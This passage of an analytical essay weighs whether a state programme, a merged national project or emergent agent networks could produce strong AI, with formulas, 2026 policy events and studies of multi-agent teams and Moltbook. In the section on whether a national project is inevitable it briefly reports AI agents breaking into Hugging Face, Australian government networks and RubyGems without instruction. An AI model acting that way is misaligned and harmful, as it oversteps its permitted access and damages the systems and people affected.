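A state that joins the race *d* years after the companies can win only if they have not already succeeded. The chance of that is e^(−*hₚd*), where *hₚ* is the private rate. After that the race continues as if both had just begun, so

state's chance = [*hₛ* ÷ (*hₛ* + *hₚ*)] × e^(−*hₚd*)

where *hₛ* is the state's rate. Suppose the companies would need five years on average, so that *hₚ* is 0.2. A state that spends $244 billion a year but starts two years late has a 25% chance of being first, down from 37%. If it starts five years late, its chance is 14%. For the $5 billion programme, a two-year delay reduces the chance from 8% to 5%.

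A programme that will probably lose can still make strong AI arrive sooner. In the same example, with *b* = 0.5 and no delay, the average wait until somebody succeeds is 1 ÷ (*hₛ* + *hₚ*). The wait is five years without a state programme. The $5 billion programme shortens it by four to five months, and the $244 billion programme shortens it to about 3.2 years. These gains assume that the state does not take staff or chips from the companies, but taking them would be hard to avoid with the larger budget.

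#### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is accumulated knowledge. With a constant rate, a team is no closer to success after ten years than on its first day. Real AI companies reuse their data, software and failed experiments, and increasingly use their own models for research, so their rate probably rises over time. If so, a late start would reduce the state's chances more than the formula implies, although a latecomer can skip approaches that others have shown to fail.

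The routes also affect one another. If the state publishes a better training method, it raises the companies' rate of success as well as its own. Strong AI then arrives sooner, but the state becomes less likely to build it first. Keeping the method secret would protect the state's chances but deny everyone else part of the benefit.

A new idea could also make the companies' spending matter much less. In the model, a state with $5 billion a year has an even chance against $725 billion if it is 12 times as efficient, since

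√(725 ÷ 5) ≈ 12

Better management of the same research would hardly produce a twelvefold difference. A different method that needed far less compute might. The state would then have to build strong AI with it before the companies learned the method. If they caught up as quickly as DeepSeek did with o1, their larger stock of chips would put them ahead again.

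## Would one national project be faster than several companies?

A state would struggle to outspend the AI companies, but it could try to combine them. The leading American companies use separate computers and hide their best methods from one another. A national project that put their staff and computers under one direction would begin with the best existing models, so it would not start years behind. But merging the companies would take time and lose some of the advantages of having several.

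### What the proposals would combine

People use "Manhattan Project for AI" for quite different plans. The best-known official one comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its 2024 report was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Congress would fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The commission did not ask the companies to merge, and its plan resembles Operation Warp Speed more than the Manhattan Project.

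Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something much closer to a merger in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and a government project to be under way by 2028. AI companies would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the staff might never become government employees.

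Other plans are international, including one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff in October 2026 as the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), the main AI laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European centre for nuclear research. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* adds that the organisation would supply its models to the participating countries.

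A government could also take charge of only the infrastructure. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim proposes a body modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that took over dams and power supply in part of the American South in the 1930s. The new body would help manage computing capacity, electricity and data.

| Proposal | What it would pool or command | What would happen to the companies |
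|---|---|---|
| The commission's programme | Public money and first place in suppliers' queues | They would stay separate |
| Situational Awareness | Researchers, chips and a new computing cluster | They would merge in a joint venture |
| The "Demis plan" | The main laboratories' research | They would merge internationally |
| Kim's public authority | Computing capacity, power and data | They would stay separate but depend on it |

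Only the two mergers would end competition between the companies. The commission's programme could make all of them faster without combining anything.

### How much time pooled computers could save

Epoch AI estimates that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and put it about a year ahead. The year follows from how fast the largest training runs have been growing:

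months gained = 12 × log *k* ÷ log *g*

Here *k* is how many times more compute pooling gives the largest project, and *g* is the yearly growth it could have expected anyway.

| Pooling multiplies compute by | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 4.5 | 13 months | 20 months |

The government could collect this gain only once. After the merger, the project's compute could grow no faster than the supply of new chips.

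Whether pooling would still multiply compute by four or five depends on whose machines the project takes. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute use less than half of the world's total. If they use 45% and the largest uses 15%, merging all five would triple the largest project's compute. To multiply it by nearly five, the government would need about 72% of the world's AI compute, roughly the share located in the United States. It would have to take machines that banks and hospitals rent from cloud companies, as well as those Meta uses to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

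Epoch AI's estimate is still plausible in late 2026, but only for a government willing to take computers away from ordinary customers. OpenAI and Anthropic use a growing share of the world's chips, which leaves less for a merger to add. But once that share stops growing, their compute will grow more slowly, so each doubling of compute will save more time. Outsiders don't know the companies' current shares well enough to say which change matters more.

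Getting a year's growth in compute early is also worth less than a year of progress, because some progress comes from better methods. If compute growth accounted for half of progress, the 13 months in the table would shrink to about six and a half. Compute's share may be higher than that, since researchers need chips to test new methods.

The pooled machines would not immediately work as one computer. Google designs its own AI chips, OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Engineers would have to adapt programs written for one kind of chip to run well on another. The data centres are also far apart, which makes a large pretraining run difficult because its chips exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because distant machines can attempt tasks separately and send back the results. The merged project could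 therefore use its extra chips for experiments and some post-training within weeks, but would need much longer to prepare a giant pretraining run.

### Shared methods and priority orders

A merged project could also use each company's secret methods. The leading companies are often only a few months apart, so none of them would gain years from sharing them. But the gain might be larger than the gap between any two companies, because they are good at different things. A team that knew how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for mathematics and how Anthropic trained its models for programming might build a model that led in both.

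Google has tried a merger like this on a smaller scale. In April 2023 it combined Google Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories that had been building separate language models. The combined laboratory released its first Gemini model about eight months later, and Google is now one of the three leading developers. The merger shows that two large laboratories can combine without losing years. It was an easy case, though, because the laboratories already had the same owner and used the same chips. They also faced competition from OpenAI, whereas a single national project would have no domestic rival. Nobody knows how fast the two laboratories would have moved separately.

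Priority orders would help less than the commission's proposal suggests, because they don't increase the supply of equipment. If the project included all the AI companies, the buyers it displaced by getting chips first would mainly be its own members. The US government could order Nvidia to serve the project first, but it can't order factories in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, to increase production. Priority would be more useful for turbines and transformers, because the project would be competing for them with power companies and other industries.

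A government can also get companies to share what they know without merging them. During the Second World War, American officials recruited about 20 drug companies to mass-produce penicillin and encouraged them to exchange technical results. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, nearly 80 times as much. Penicillin was already a proven drug, so the companies only had to learn how to make it in quantity. If strong AI needs only more of what companies already do, a similar exchange could bring much of the benefit of a merger and take less time to set up. Congress might have to relax competition law to allow it.

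### What a merger could slow down

A merger could leave researchers trying fewer methods. Suppose three companies try three different methods, each with a 30% chance of producing strong AI within five years. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A merged project that put all its resources into one method would have to raise that method's chance of success from 30% to 66% to match three separate efforts. More money can't do that if the method rests on a mistaken idea. The director could fund all three methods, as General Groves did with uranium enrichment, but that would keep much of the duplication the merger was supposed to remove. Today's companies use similar methods, so their chances of success are not independent, and a merger would lower the overall chance by less than this example implies. The reduction would be larger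 if today's approach stopped improving and researchers had to look for another.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most careful comparison of the two arrangements. Forethought expects that pooling compute would speed up American work, but that more bureaucracy and less innovation would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought does not claim to know whether a single project would make the United States faster or put it further ahead. It tentatively concludes that such a project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, a serious objection that would apply just as much to an extremely fast project.

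Safety problems would also delay a single project more than several companies. When OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days in September 2026, other companies could continue. If all American frontier research had belonged to one project, its managers might have had to stop everything. They would also find it easier to agree to a long pause, because no American rival could overtake them. Many people would consider that a good reason for a merger, but longer pauses would make strong AI arrive later.

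#### Customers and revenue

The Manhattan Project did not have to give up any customers. Gibbons quotes two other writers who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a generally useful AI model to the public. They are worried about danger, but the difference also affects speed. A secret project that stopped selling models would need taxes or borrowing to replace the income that now pays for much of the companies' compute. The state could let the companies keep selling older models, as some of them might insist, but some of the pooled chips would then be needed to serve customers.

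#### Clearances and staff

Situational Awareness argues for a merger mainly on security grounds. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company could not stop China from stealing its models, and that researchers would have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave. These measures might help the United States build strong AI first by keeping China from catching up, but they would do little to speed up the research.

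Security clearances would probably slow a national project at the beginning. In early 2025 a Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months, and people who are not US citizens usually can't get one. Requiring clearances would therefore exclude many of the researchers the project needed. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many have since become citizens, and the government could make exceptions for others or let them work on less secret problems.

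Excluding them could also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his US clearance in 1950 over suspected Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development.

Strict secrecy also conflicts with one of the main reasons to merge, which is to share knowledge. If researchers may see only what their jobs require, many of the barriers that used to separate the companies will reappear inside the project. Someone working on chips might never hear about a training method that would change the chips' design. Allowing free discussion inside the secure site would avoid some of this but increase the risk of leaks.

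Researchers could refuse to join because of their shares, or because they chose their employer for its policies, as some did. A government could offer them money, or appeal to their patriotism in an emergency, but it can't easily force people to come up with good ideas.

These problems could cancel out the time that pooling saves. If the merger took a year and research ran at half speed during it, the project would lose six months. It would still save about seven of the 13 months in the table if progress depended only on compute, but almost none if compute accounted for only half of progress. Companies might also order fewer chips while they waited to see if the government would take them over. The project would save more time if the merger took three months and the staff stayed, but it would delay strong AI if lawsuits stretched the merger to two years.

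### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. Situational Awareness compares AI to the Covid pandemic, when the US government ignored the danger for weeks and then committed more than a tenth of GDP almost at once. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps an attack on critical computer systems, to prompt a similar response.

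Events in 2026 partly fit this forecast. Infobae reports that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Australian government networks and the software library RubyGems without being told to. But the US government responded with a voluntary agreement and a task force, not by merging the companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028 and he expected officials to act late, so the prediction could still come true.

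Forethought rejects the view that a single project is inevitable. One good reason to doubt it is that a government can get much of what it wants from separate companies. It can buy their best models for the military, make them protect their secrets and forbid dangerous releases. Armies have depended on steel, electricity and explosives without governments putting the development of each into one national project.

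Frontier AI may differ from those technologies because it depends on a few enormous data centres. A government could find and seize them, much as it can control uranium enrichment plants. This makes a takeover possible, but a state that can control the data centres may see less need to merge the companies' research.

The outcome may depend mostly on how much warning the government gets. If AI systems can do many office jobs several years before they can do AI research on their own, the economic shock would alarm officials while there was still time to bring the largest computers under public control. Any later strong AI would then probably come from a state-directed project. If the same system could do both, a company might use it to build its successor before Congress had decided on a merger. The state could still take over the company at that point, but the company would have built strong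 AI first.

Gibbons criticises the nuclear comparison for different reasons. She examines who commands nuclear weapons and AI, how each can be made safe, and how the Manhattan Project shapes the debate. She wants to give the US government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Her argument is about risk, and she gives no reason to think a national project would be slow. If anything, a project that built strong AI sooner would leave the government less time to deal with those threats.

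### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The debate became more practical in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models, one against mass surveillance of Americans and the other against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate*.

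Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. Fortune magazine, as quoted by SoylentNews, called this "a sort of soft nationalization". Such an order might have changed how Anthropic's models were used, but it would not have given the government a team able to build new models.

Answering questions online about OpenAI's agreement, Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory and that he favoured a close partnership instead. He was discussing whether elected governments or private companies should have more power over AI. Although people often quote the remark as support for nationalisation, he did not claim that a government would be faster. At the same event, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said that its contracts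 would not force it to give the Defense Department an AGI.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warns in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that the government will nationalise his industry if technology companies take away office workers' jobs and also refuse to help the military. His forecast depends more on public anger than on whether a state could build better models.

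#### Public stakes

By the summer the discussion had turned to partial ownership. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading AI company. A stake of that size would not pool chips or researchers, so it could affect speed only indirectly, through the companies' costs and decisions.

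*The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, suggests that a public stake in OpenAI might lower the company's borrowing costs and bring faster permits for data centres. But politicians might also interfere with business decisions, as the French government did when it used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures. An AI company might similarly keep an outdated data centre open because it employed people in an important district. The size of the effect would depend on the rights attached to the shares. A fund with 5% of the votes could not normally stop a decision on its own, but some governments hold "golden shares" that carry a veto.

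Critics of government ownership have mostly objected to it on principle. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for accepting federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes calls for central control as a familiar reaction to powerful new technology.

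#### Calls for full nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few rich owners should not control it. Many readers thought he was proposing to rescue the companies' investors. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that he would never support a bailout and wanted the state to seize the companies.

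His argument concerns who should hold power, but the choice between buying and confiscating would also affect how quickly the state could use what it took. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, so buying it would cost as much as five years of an Apollo-sized AI programme. Confiscation might not avoid this cost, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and the owners would go to court. Confiscation would also wipe out the shares of the researchers the state most needed to keep.

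### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is less of a national project than it sounds. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

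The force coordinates policy and will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, that deadline falls in early February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the force's charter allows an extension or a transfer of its work to a government agency, and leaves the companies mainly responsible for managing risks.

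Clayton wants the United States to win the race, and told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But the administration expects the companies to win it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The government's actions since then fit that preference. The Justice Department's own task force, announced in November, coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors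 by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Neither the task force nor these commitments pool the companies' computers or research.

The force, whose leaders include the Pentagon's technology chief, could still recommend a national project in its report. The government already has legal powers it could use to give the companies priority for equipment. But Congress would still have to fund a merged project, so serious work could hardly begin before late 2027.

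### Forecasts and a fictional merger

Forecasts of who will control strong AI differ partly because people define control differently. Aschenbrenner counts a joint venture as a government project even if its staff work for private companies. When Altman called a government project unlikely, he seems to have meant one that the government would run itself. Both could be right if the state ended up directing the companies through contracts. Many participants in the workshop Sebastien Laye described were also doubtful, but they met before the incidents of 2026. These forecasts have no precedent to draw on, because no country has merged its frontier AI companies.

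The best-known description of such mergers is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. In it, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. It moves researchers and new chips to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station, where the country's leading company and the others work together and share results. The merged effort controls about half of China's AI compute but remains some months behind the Americans. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the leading American model.

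In one of the story's two endings, the American president also forces a merger, using the Defense Production Act to move computers from the weaker companies to the strongest. That company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. By the formula above, this 2.5-fold increase would save about eight months if the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year.

The scenario is useful for thinking through how a merger might work, but it is not evidence that one would succeed. As of December 2026, China had not announced anything like it, and its leading companies still released competing models. Only about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in China, so even if a real merger pooled all of it, the project would have less than the 15% assumed above for the largest American company.

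## Could strong AI emerge without anyone building it?

A national project, a DARPA programme or a private company would set out to build strong AI, whereas emergent strong AI would appear in a system that people had built for other purposes. Some writers think that a large computer network might become intelligent. Others think that many limited AI systems might together do everything a person can, or that a search modelled on evolution might produce intelligence without anyone understanding how it works.

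### Could a network wake up?

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge helped to popularise the idea that a computer network could become intelligent. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and listed several ways it might arise. One was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up". He described the internet as a tool that combined machines with millions of intelligent people. But a network whose intelligence comes only from the people using it is not strong AI.

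Vinge did not explain how connecting computers would make them intelligent, but Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, proposed a mechanism. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen suggested that the web could learn roughly as a brain does, by strengthening the links that people use. If many readers went from a page about floods to one about drains and then to one about insurance, the web would add a direct link from floods to insurance. Heylighen and Bollen tested this on a site of 150 common nouns, where visitors repeatedly chose the word most closely related to the one they were looking at. The site's links gradually came to reflect people's associations. Heylighen called the larger vision a "global brain", but in this experiment people made all the judgements about which words belonged together.

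For a network to become intelligent by itself, something would have to preserve the changes that made it more intelligent. Natural selection did this for animals, and training does it for language models. Nothing similar acts on the internet as a whole. Its engineers keep the equipment and rules that deliver data quickly, cheaply and reliably. If a chance change made the network slightly better at bookkeeping, nobody would notice and nothing would make the change spread.

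The internet's size alone does not give it general ability. Five billion smartphones with ten billion transistors each would contain 5 × 10¹⁹ transistors, while a human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a transistor is much simpler than a connection in the brain. But if a huge number of connected parts were enough, the internet should have shown some general ability by now. Every cognitive task on it is done by its users or by software that somebody programmed or trained.

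Some of that software does improve through feedback. A video site's programs learn which clips keep people watching, and spammers and spam filters adapt to each other. But companies built these learning systems, and the feedback rewards something narrow, such as holding a viewer's attention.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly considers the idea that the internet could become intelligent by itself. He finds it more plausible that engineers would spend many years adding better search, data formats and software agents, until the web needed only one more ingredient to become intelligent. In his version, thousands of people would build the parts deliberately but be surprised by what the parts could do together.

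Even if the internet already has a mind too alien for people to recognise, as a believer in the waking network could argue, it is not strong AI in the sense used here unless it can also do the work.

### Many limited systems that add up to a general one

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a more practical version of emergence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to offer many AI services, each with a limited task such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. One service would develop new services, so a customer who needed something new could order it. Together, the services would be general, although no single service was.

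In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They suggest that strong AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. In their example, a coordinating agent preparing a financial report asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

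Part of the gain comes from sending each task to the right agent. Suppose one agent succeeds at 90% of legal tasks and 20% of programming tasks, and a second agent has the opposite strengths. Either agent alone would succeed at 55% of an even mix. If a router picks the better agent with probability *r*, the pair's success rate is

0.9*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)

A router that always chose the right agent would raise the pair's success rate to 90%, and one that chose correctly 80% of the time would raise it to 76%. But routing only makes better use of skills the agents already have. If neither agent can learn a new job over several months, adding a router won't give the pair that ability.

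Trade between agents could fill such gaps. An agent that needs a report in Finnish could pay a translation agent, then charge its own customer for the report. If many customers wanted Finnish reports, somebody would have a reason to build a better Finnish agent. Unlike the internet as a whole, a market of agents therefore has a process that rewards useful cognitive work. Tomašev and colleagues also expect cheap specialists to remain in use alongside the best general models, because most tasks do not justify the price of a frontier model.

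The network would grow faster if agents could find and pay one another easily. Common protocols already make this easier, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and Google's Agent2Agent for communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduced a much better coordinator. They would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also accept a weaker form of patchwork in which people do narrow jobs for the agents, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. This would not meet the definition of strong AI used here if the agents needed people for cognitive tasks.

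Mistakes could cancel out much of the gain. If a job passes through 20 agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job will be right only about 36% of the time, since

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Agents could check one another's work, but each check takes time and compute.

Single models have also become more capable since the patchwork paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that would take a person three hours. By spring 2026, METR estimated the task length for one Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. A patchwork of agents will be the first strong AI only if it overcomes the remaining limits before a single model does.

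### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much combining agents improves performance. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In another, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

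| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of the best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the wall. A team divided even trivial steps, with one agent looking up the recipe and another checking the inventory. It used much of its budget on messages. The worst kind of team did 70% worse than a single agent on these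 tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the effect of using a team instead of one agent was almost zero, at −0.3%. Teams whose agents worked separately without checking one another did worst, succeeding 37% of the time, compared with about 47% for one agent. This is evidence against the idea that a crowd of agents will become more capable without any organisation.

Talking also becomes expensive as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns that a team of *n* agents took:

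turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

One agent took about 7 turns, and the formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten. The prediction extrapolates from small teams, and a better way of organising the agents could change it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit in software development, where each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight.

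Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teams will become less useful as models improve. In 15 of 16 cases across two sets of tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. But the relationship behind it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. They also used 2025 models and gave each attempt a small budget, averaging 4,800 tokens, or pieces of text. A team with far more compute might do better on long projects.

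Another experiment, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents can combine information when none of them has all of it. It used 30 kinds of computing problem and teams of 2 to 100 agents, with the data for each problem split among the agents in a team. For example, each agent might hold part of a list of numbers, and the team had to find the largest number or sort the whole list. The agents decided for themselves what to tell one another. Across 1,620 experiments, the best of three models produced correct answers only 37% of the time. On the hardest problems, teams of 50 or more never succeeded.

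The agents talked to each other but still failed. On the easiest problems, the best model's answers scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for full correctness, which suggests that the agents often had the information they needed but combined it badly. Having more agents did not make up for the weakness of each one. Newer agents might do better, because Liu and colleagues used freely downloadable models that were already well behind the best private ones by late 2026.

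### A social network for agents

The teams in these experiments had a task and an organiser. Moltbook is closer to a test of spontaneous emergence. This discussion site for AI agents opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Their posts described a new religion, a private language and the end of humanity, and some observers took them as a sign that machine intelligence was emerging.

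People had written much of the drama, or at least prompted it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that follows its automatic schedule should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps giving it instructions will post irregularly. For each agent, Li calculated

irregularity = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

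Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests they acted autonomously, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement. The rest were unclear. None of the six most widely shared episodes clearly began with an autonomous agent. Irregular posting can have other causes, such as technical faults, but after a 44-hour shutdown in which agents had to be reconnected by hand, the irregular ones returned first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

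The site as a whole was also very bad at solving problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used a strict definition of collective intelligence, under which a group must do better than its best member:

*g* > max(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *fₙ*)

Here *g* is the group's result and each *f* is the result of one agent working alone. The researchers posted 2,158 very hard exam questions on Moltbook, which by then had more than two million registered agents. Only 35 of the questions (1.6%) received replies, and the discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of all 2,158. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Even on the 35 questions that received replies, the discussions did worse than either model.

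Easier tests suggested that the main problem was a lack of participation. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply, but 11 of the 12 agents that attempted an answer got it right. They also asked agents to continue a simple count, and 35 of those 50 posts got no reply. The agents had no particular reason to answer. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that a large number of agents does not produce intelligence by itself, but weak evidence about a market that pays agents for correct answers.

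*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of conversation in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on sites for people, and 91.4% of agents that started a discussion never returned to it. Much of the agents' behaviour came directly from instruction files written by Moltbook's operators. Agents ignored general advice to vote for good posts until the operators made voting a step in the agents' checklist.

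Other researchers found more social order. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity on the site over eight months had many of the statistical patterns of human communities. These findings are compatible with the failed tests, because a group can respond to social rewards and share norms without being able to solve a hard problem.

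A shared task seems to matter more than the number of agents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that in the agent incidents of 2026, agents working on a hard problem coordinated well enough to do things none could have done alone. If a patchwork of agents does become strong AI, it is therefore more likely to grow out of organised work than out of a place where agents only talk.

### Could evolution do it again?

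Evolution produced human intelligence, the clearest case of general intelligence that nobody designed. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed using a similar process to create general intelligence in computers. Researchers usually invent the parts of an AI system and try to fit them together. Clune suggested building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would itself search for better network designs and better ways of learning, and keep producing new problems for its systems to learn from. He argued that either approach could reach general AI first.

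POET, a program Clune developed with colleagues at Uber, shows how the search for new problems can work. It created obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and trained walkers on them. It also tried walkers from one course on another. This let some walkers learn to cross difficult ground that they could not master by training on it directly. But the walkers learned only to walk, and the researchers had designed the simulated world and the kinds of obstacle in it.

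#### The cost of repeating natural history

Repeating what nature did would take an enormous amount of compute. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much would be needed to simulate the nervous systems of Earth's animals over a billion years. They assumed that all the animals alive at any time had about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature, so it would need

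10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

for the whole year. Because a neuron can be simulated in more or less detail, Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The Apollo-sized AI programme that Berg and Ho imagined would have about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. Even the lowest estimate is about 600 million times as much. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 22 years to close that gap and 37 years to reach the figure of 10³⁷.

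These estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could make the total much higher. On the other hand, much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. An engineer could avoid that waste and test reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and saw no good way to choose between these figures. A reduction of ten powers of ten would bring the lowest estimate within reach of the Apollo-sized programme, but the figure of 10³⁷ would still be about 60,000 times too high.

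#### What human evolution does not prove

Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't conclude that intelligence isn't very hard to produce just because blind evolution produced it. Even if evolution produced intelligent beings on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, those beings would look back and find that it had succeeded on their planet, because there would be nobody on the others to ask the question. We may therefore be able to infer little from our own existence about how hard it was for humans to evolve.

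Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who actually exist. If only intelligent beings count as observers, every observer will live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether this is easy or hard, so our existence is no evidence either way. Another view adds the self-indication assumption, that our existence is a reason to favour theories on which many observers like us exist. On that view, our existence strongly suggests that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers if it did. Critics find it odd that anyone could learn so much about biology just from existing.

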